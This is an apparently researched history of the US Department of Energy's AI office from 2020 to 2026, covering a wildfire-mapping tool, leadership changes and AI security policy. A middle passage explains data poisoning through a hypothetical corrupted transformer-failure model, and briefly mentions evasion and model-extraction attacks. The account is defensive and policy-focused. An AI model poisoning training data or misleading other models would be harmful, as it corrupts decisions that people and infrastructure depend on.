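RADR-Fire was probably not just the JAIC's prototype renamed, since it grew out of years of work on satellite images, while the JAIC's tool analyzed live video from aircraft. The laboratory may have used some of the JAIC's algorithms, or only its money and experience, but the public accounts do not make clear which.

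The difference matters to a fire crew because a drone can film a fire continuously, while a satellite can capture it only when passing over. Satellite images typically took four to six hours to become available, after which RADR needed only 7 to 10 minutes to process them, according to FedScoop's *How PNNL is leveraging AI and ML to enhance infrastructure resiliency*, an article paid for by Microsoft. The result was more current than an eight-hour-old map, but it was not the "near real-time information" that Ingstad had promised when she announced First Five.

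Bafaty's year ended in August 2021, while RADR-Fire was still being tested. The US Forest Service was comparing the tool's maps of fire boundaries with maps it had already verified, according to The Spokesman-Review's *As wildfires overwhelm the West, officials try to predict their path*. Sean Triplett of the Forest Service was enthusiastic, but said that having it ready for the next fire season would be his "pie-in-the-sky dream". He described the sort of mistake the tool would have to avoid, such as missing burned grassland. The ground there cools so quickly that a heat sensor can miss the burned area, while a trained analyst can tell from the surroundings what happened.

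Even so, some responders were already trying it. A longer version of the article in The Chronicle describes a test earlier that year on the Joseph Canyon fire, on the border of Washington and Oregon. That August the team also received a request to use it on the Bulldog Mountain fire, one of the smaller fires that had no mapping aircraft because they were all assigned to larger fires. Satellite maps may be most valuable in such cases, since a map a few hours old is much better than none.

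The tool seems to have spread after that. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2022) reported that RADR-Fire had helped firefighters during the 2021 season. The laboratory's later page, *Rapid Analytics for Disaster Response*, lists the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the National Interagency Fire Center and numerous utilities among RADR's users, and puts its total at "hundreds of events" since 2014. When that page was written, RADR-Fire covered every fire in the continental United States. These are the laboratory's own claims, and they don't show how often a commander changed a decision because of a map. But the laboratory names users who could contradict it, and the Forest Service trial shows that outsiders took the tool seriously.

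It is unclear how much credit First Five deserves for RADR, which was six years old when the consortium began and had several sponsors. Microsoft had co-chaired the consortium, but the article it paid for mentions only the JAIC's support, not AITO or First Five. First Five seems to drop out of public view after June 2021, and there is no sign of a finished tool that its members built together from scratch.

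The JAIC's original video tool is even harder to trace. Smith (2024) reports in *Guard Employs AI to Battle Wildfires, Improve Disaster Response* that in April 2024 the National Guard was preparing Project Theia, a system that uses AI to mark fires and landmarks on a digital map from military aircraft video. The Guard expected to use it in California that summer. The JAIC had set out to test something very similar with the California Guard five years earlier. If the JAIC's tool had come into regular use, the Guard would hardly have needed to build Theia, unless Theia grew out of the older tool, which Smith does not mention.

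## Warnings on AI security, the departure and the handover, from October 2020

Ingstad had brought up attacks on AI systems with the embassy attachés in February 2020 and in the June request for information. In the autumn, they became the main subject she spoke about in public. She also announced that DOE would write ethical principles for AI, partly to defend against these attacks.

### Protecting the AI itself

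That autumn Ingstad visited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to see how its researchers used AI to protect the power grid. In the next newsletter, Ingstad (2020) argued that the AI needed protection too, because it was becoming central to "high consequence systems with little room for failure" and relied on data, models and algorithms that adversaries were trying to corrupt. If they succeeded, people would base decisions on false results, and autonomous machines would become less reliable.

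One such attack is data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from. Suppose a utility trains software to recognize failing transformers from years of temperature readings, and an intruder relabels the overheating ones as healthy. The software learns that overheating is normal and gives no warning when a transformer starts to fail, and checking its code for bugs would not reveal the problem.

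AITO made the same distinction a year later in the Department of Energy slides *Cybersecurity Awareness* (2021). According to the slides, conventional cyberattacks exploit mistakes in code, while adversarial AI exploits the limits of the algorithms and their dependence on data. An attacker can also feed misleading inputs to a finished model without altering the training data, or study the model's outputs to work out what is inside it.

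Ingstad also claimed that investment in protecting AI had "yet to rise to the level of the threat". This is hard to check because she gave no spending figures and described no attack on a DOE system. The Secretary's advisers had given a similar warning in August on thin evidence, but they had also found that security was an afterthought in the AI projects they saw, which makes underinvestment plausible. The newsletter featured blockchain pilots for the grid, a network analysis tool called Ripples, and SOPHIA, software that monitors energy companies' networks for intruders. All of these could help protect infrastructure, but the newsletter didn't present any of them as a way to protect an AI model from bad data.

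AITO assigned the problem to Scott Gorman, who joined as a 2021 Presidential Innovation Fellow under a program that brings technologists into government for limited terms. He was to focus on protecting DOE's data and algorithms "from external corruption". A second fellow, Tricia Martinez, would work on preparing DOE's employees for AI. One specialist was a substantial commitment for an office with seven funded posts, but he could not inspect hundreds of projects himself. Gorman could probably have helped most by writing guidance for the people running them. It is unclear what came of the fellowship.

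### Ethical principles and the playbook

In October 2020 Ingstad told a Microsoft conference that DOE would draft its own principles for how it develops, deploys and shares AI, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department will draft its own ethical AI principles*. AITO was looking at two other agencies' principles, both natural models for a department that maintains nuclear weapons and does research for the military. The Defense Department's principles, adopted in February after more than four months of work, focused on keeping the military in control of its AI and able to understand the AI's decisions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, had followed in July with principles and a framework for deciding when and how to use AI.

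Ingstad proposed a permanent record of every change to DOE's data, including who had approved it, and a tool to check algorithms for bias. Somebody would first have to test the tool for bias in its own training. She thought the tool would help with security as well as ethics, which makes some sense, since data that misrepresents the world can produce both biased and poisoned models.

In the transformer example, a record of changes would show who altered the labels. The record would not help if the data was already false when the utility bought it, which is presumably why Ingstad also asked whether DOE understood the "provenance" of its data. A bias checker might easily miss the attack, because the model would go wrong only in the rare cases the attacker chose.

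Her remarks, as FedScoop reported them, did not address how much control people should keep over machines' decisions, which the Defense Department had concentrated on. That is a large gap for the Energy Department, which has nuclear weapons programs, though a conference talk was perhaps not the place to fill it.

DOE does not seem to have published its own ethical principles. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for trustworthy AI across much of the federal government, and DOE may have thought a separate set unnecessary. In March 2022 Pamela Isom, by then AITO's director, referred to "our responsible and trustworthy principles", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DoE to Release AI Risk Management Playbook in FY2023*. She may have meant the order's principles.

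By October 2021 AITO had given DOE staff a playbook, a searchable guide to more than 100 AI risks and ways to reduce them. Users could filter it by project stage, type of risk or principle of trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk's *DoE Director on Agency's Plan to Advance Trustworthy AI*.

In slides from the same month, AITO recommended a "data chain of custody", similar to the record of changes Ingstad had wanted. It told project teams to ask who had compiled and labelled their data, who had trained the model and whether anyone could have subverted the training. It also described AI in "high consequence areas with little room for failure", almost exactly her phrase from the previous autumn. So some of the thinking behind the playbook probably dates from Ingstad's time, although MeriTalk credited the work to Isom and her team.

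In March 2022 Isom said the public would get the playbook in fiscal 2023. AITO released it slightly early, in August 2022 (Cooper, 2022, *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development*). The playbook offered advice, and it is unclear how many projects followed it. A later Department of Energy policy goes further by setting requirements for how the department's own staff use generative AI, but it leaves contractors, who run most of the national laboratories, under existing rules.

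### The December farewell

AITO told subscribers that the October/November newsletter would be the last of 2020, but in December it sent them a farewell from Ingstad. Her departure was therefore probably not public, and perhaps not decided, when the newsletter went out.

Much of the message, which the Department of Energy published under Ingstad's name, lists achievements such as the office's funding, its charter and the AIX database. Ingstad also made a stronger claim about the partnerships than DOE had made before. She wrote that AITO "was called on to lead DOE's efforts" in both the First Five Consortium and the COVID-19 Insights Partnership, but did not say who had called on it. The claim is easy to believe for First Five, which AITO co-chaired, but her statement is the main evidence that the office led DOE's efforts in the COVID-19 partnership.

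In the message, Ingstad listed adversarial AI among several areas of "great progress", though the fellow hired to work on it had only just joined. She did not mention the ethical principles. She ended by telling readers that DOE was "now organized" and "laser-focused" on developing and applying AI. Four months earlier, the Secretary's advisers had written that the department still lacked a coordinated AI strategy.

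She thanked Rick Perry for creating the office, and Secretary Brouillette, Deputy Secretary Mark Menezes and Under Secretary Dabbar for their support. She also thanked AITO's staff and "the broader AI community". She did not mention Dimitri Kusnezov, whom later biographies credit with setting up the office.

The message gives no reason for leaving, no last day, no next job and no successor. It is signed "Director", so she was still in the post when she wrote it. Otherwise the dates are sparse:

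- On 9 November 2020 she was due to speak at an event on AI partnerships, where the program listed Ingstad's *Presentation from DOE AI Office (AITO)*.
- On 19 January 2021 the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page still called her the director, but only in the summary of an old blog post. The page did not list the December newsletter, so it was probably just out of date.
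- In April 2021 Isom became acting director.

Ingstad therefore left between December and April, most likely within a few weeks of the message.

It is also unclear whether Ingstad was a political appointee, who would normally leave when the president's term ended, or a career official, who could stay. She called the job "this appointment", but the government uses that word for career hires too. Isom had worked at DOE since at least 2018 and stayed through the change of president, so she was probably a career official. If so, the director did not have to be a political appointee, but Ingstad could still have been one, because many senior federal jobs are open to both. Ingstad left shortly before a new president took office, but the timing does not show why.

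### Isom's succession

No public source names the person who ran AITO between Ingstad and Isom. On 25 March 2021 Kathleen Hogan, the acting under secretary for science and energy, signed an order addressed to the office's director by title only.

The Department of Energy's *Redelegation Order No. S4-DEL-AI1-2021* (2021) is a rare public record of the director's formal powers, and the powers it lists are modest. The director could create, merge or close units within AITO, as long as the office kept to its approved budget and staffing, but this power mattered little in an office with only a handful of people. Only the Secretary could move work between AITO and other parts of the department. The order also gave the director no authority over employees or contractors of the National Nuclear Security Administration. It does not cover AITO's coordinating role, so it doesn't show what the unpublished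 charter allowed.

Isom took over as acting director in April, and DOE announced her permanent appointment on 2 August in *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* (2021). She had more than 25 years' experience in modernizing computer systems, including senior jobs at IBM and Dell. Unlike Ingstad, who had come from outside the department, Isom had been DOE's deputy chief information officer for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation since 2018. She had also helped to build AIX, AITO's main product.

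DOE said that Isom would improve coordination and partnerships in areas "ranging from national security to climate resilience to energy justice". Ingstad had also pursued coordination, partnerships and national security, but the vision and mission that AITO published during her tenure did not include climate resilience or energy justice, which concerns who pays for the energy system and who benefits from it. DOE organized the office's September 2021 plan around a series of questions, including how AI investments could serve climate resilience, energy justice, equity and cybersecurity, and whether DOE was planning to use AI on problems with no data sets to learn from, such as some involving explosives or nuclear materials. But the plan also kept the aim of "international AI leadership".

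The two directors were closest on adversarial AI. In March 2022 Isom warned that an attacker could distort a model already in use and "we may not even know". But she talked more about AI as a tool for defenders. In October 2021, MeriTalk reported, she said that defenders, unlike their adversaries, used AI too little in cybersecurity. Ingstad had also welcomed AI's growing role in cybersecurity, so the two differed mainly in emphasis.

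### The end of AITO

In April 2022 Deputy Secretary David Turk approved the charter of an AI Advancement Council, which would set priorities for the department and advise AITO on strategy, according to OpenGov Asia. Its first meeting was due in June, according to FedScoop's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office (AITO)*, an index of the outlet's coverage. The planned members included under secretaries, whom the Secretary's advisers had wanted to involve in 2020. Isom led the council, so AITO's director now had a regular way to reach officials senior enough to direct the program offices. Ingstad had planned a working group, but it had apparently never met.

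Isom had little time to use the council before she stepped down on 9 September 2022. A DOE spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had not announced a replacement.

Two months later, on 9 November, Heidi Shyu of the Defense Department swore in Ingstad as managing director of the National Security Innovation Network, which connects the military with universities and start-ups. Ingstad's farewell message had not mentioned climate change, but the network's announcement listed it first among the goals of the AI projects her DOE team had tracked.

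DOE had dissolved AITO by 13 December 2023, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*. A spokesperson confirmed this to FedScoop and said the Office of Science and the chief information officer would take over much of AITO's work. Bridget Carper, who held Isom's former job as deputy chief information officer, became DOE's "responsible AI official".

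The day before, DOE had launched an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology, E&E News reported in *DOE launches AI office*. Its director, Helena Fu, was also the department's first chief AI officer. An executive order from President Biden had required both the office and the post, according to Taylor's *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (2023). The office was to coordinate the laboratories' research on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors, build partnerships and inform policy.

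DOE's spokesperson said that recent progress in AI called for "a dedicated, cross-departmental effort", which is a fair description of what Perry had set up AITO to be four years earlier. DOE could perhaps have given AITO the extra subjects instead, and the spokesperson's statement does not explain why it didn't.

AITO's name reappeared in autumn 2025, when the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page listed a new mission for the office, to "establish the Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". The lab would gather data from the 17 national laboratories and use it to train foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. It would also explore a "self-driving" laboratory that could run experiments largely by itself. The page listed a team of four, led by Ritankar Das, who had founded several AI companies.

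DOE had probably not formally revived the office. The page gave contact details for "The Office of Placeholder" and elsewhere named the "Office of Scientific Superintelligence" as the body in charge. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), dated that October, leaves AITO out of its long list of offices active in AI. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, lists the offices under the under secretary for science on DOE's January 2025 chart, and AITO is not among them. A small new team was most likely using the old office's web page.

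The strategy shows that some of the concerns of 2020 outlasted AITO. It lists "persistent data silos" among the department's problems and describes a test facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that checks AI models for weaknesses and resistance to attack before anyone relies on them in the energy system. Ingstad had called for this sort of investment, but DOE's cybersecurity office runs the facility.

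DOE reorganized again in November 2025, creating an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and renaming Fu's former office the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, according to the Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025). Both offices report to the Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil. Dabbar held that position when he supervised AITO. The new AI office may have taken over some of the emerging technology office's functions, but DOE did not answer questions about the new office's focus, according to FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices*.

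Gil also directs the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced that month. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The mission is building a platform to connect DOE's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data, and in July 2026 DOE announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025, since updated). AITO had faced some of the same coordination problems with an annual budget of $2.5 million. Gil has had to rebut reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

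AITO does not appear to be operating in 2026. Neither DOE's main Genesis Mission page nor its general page on AI mentions it. By December 2026 the general page had become *What is Super Intelligence?*, which defines the term as systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", a definition that would also fit ordinary AI.
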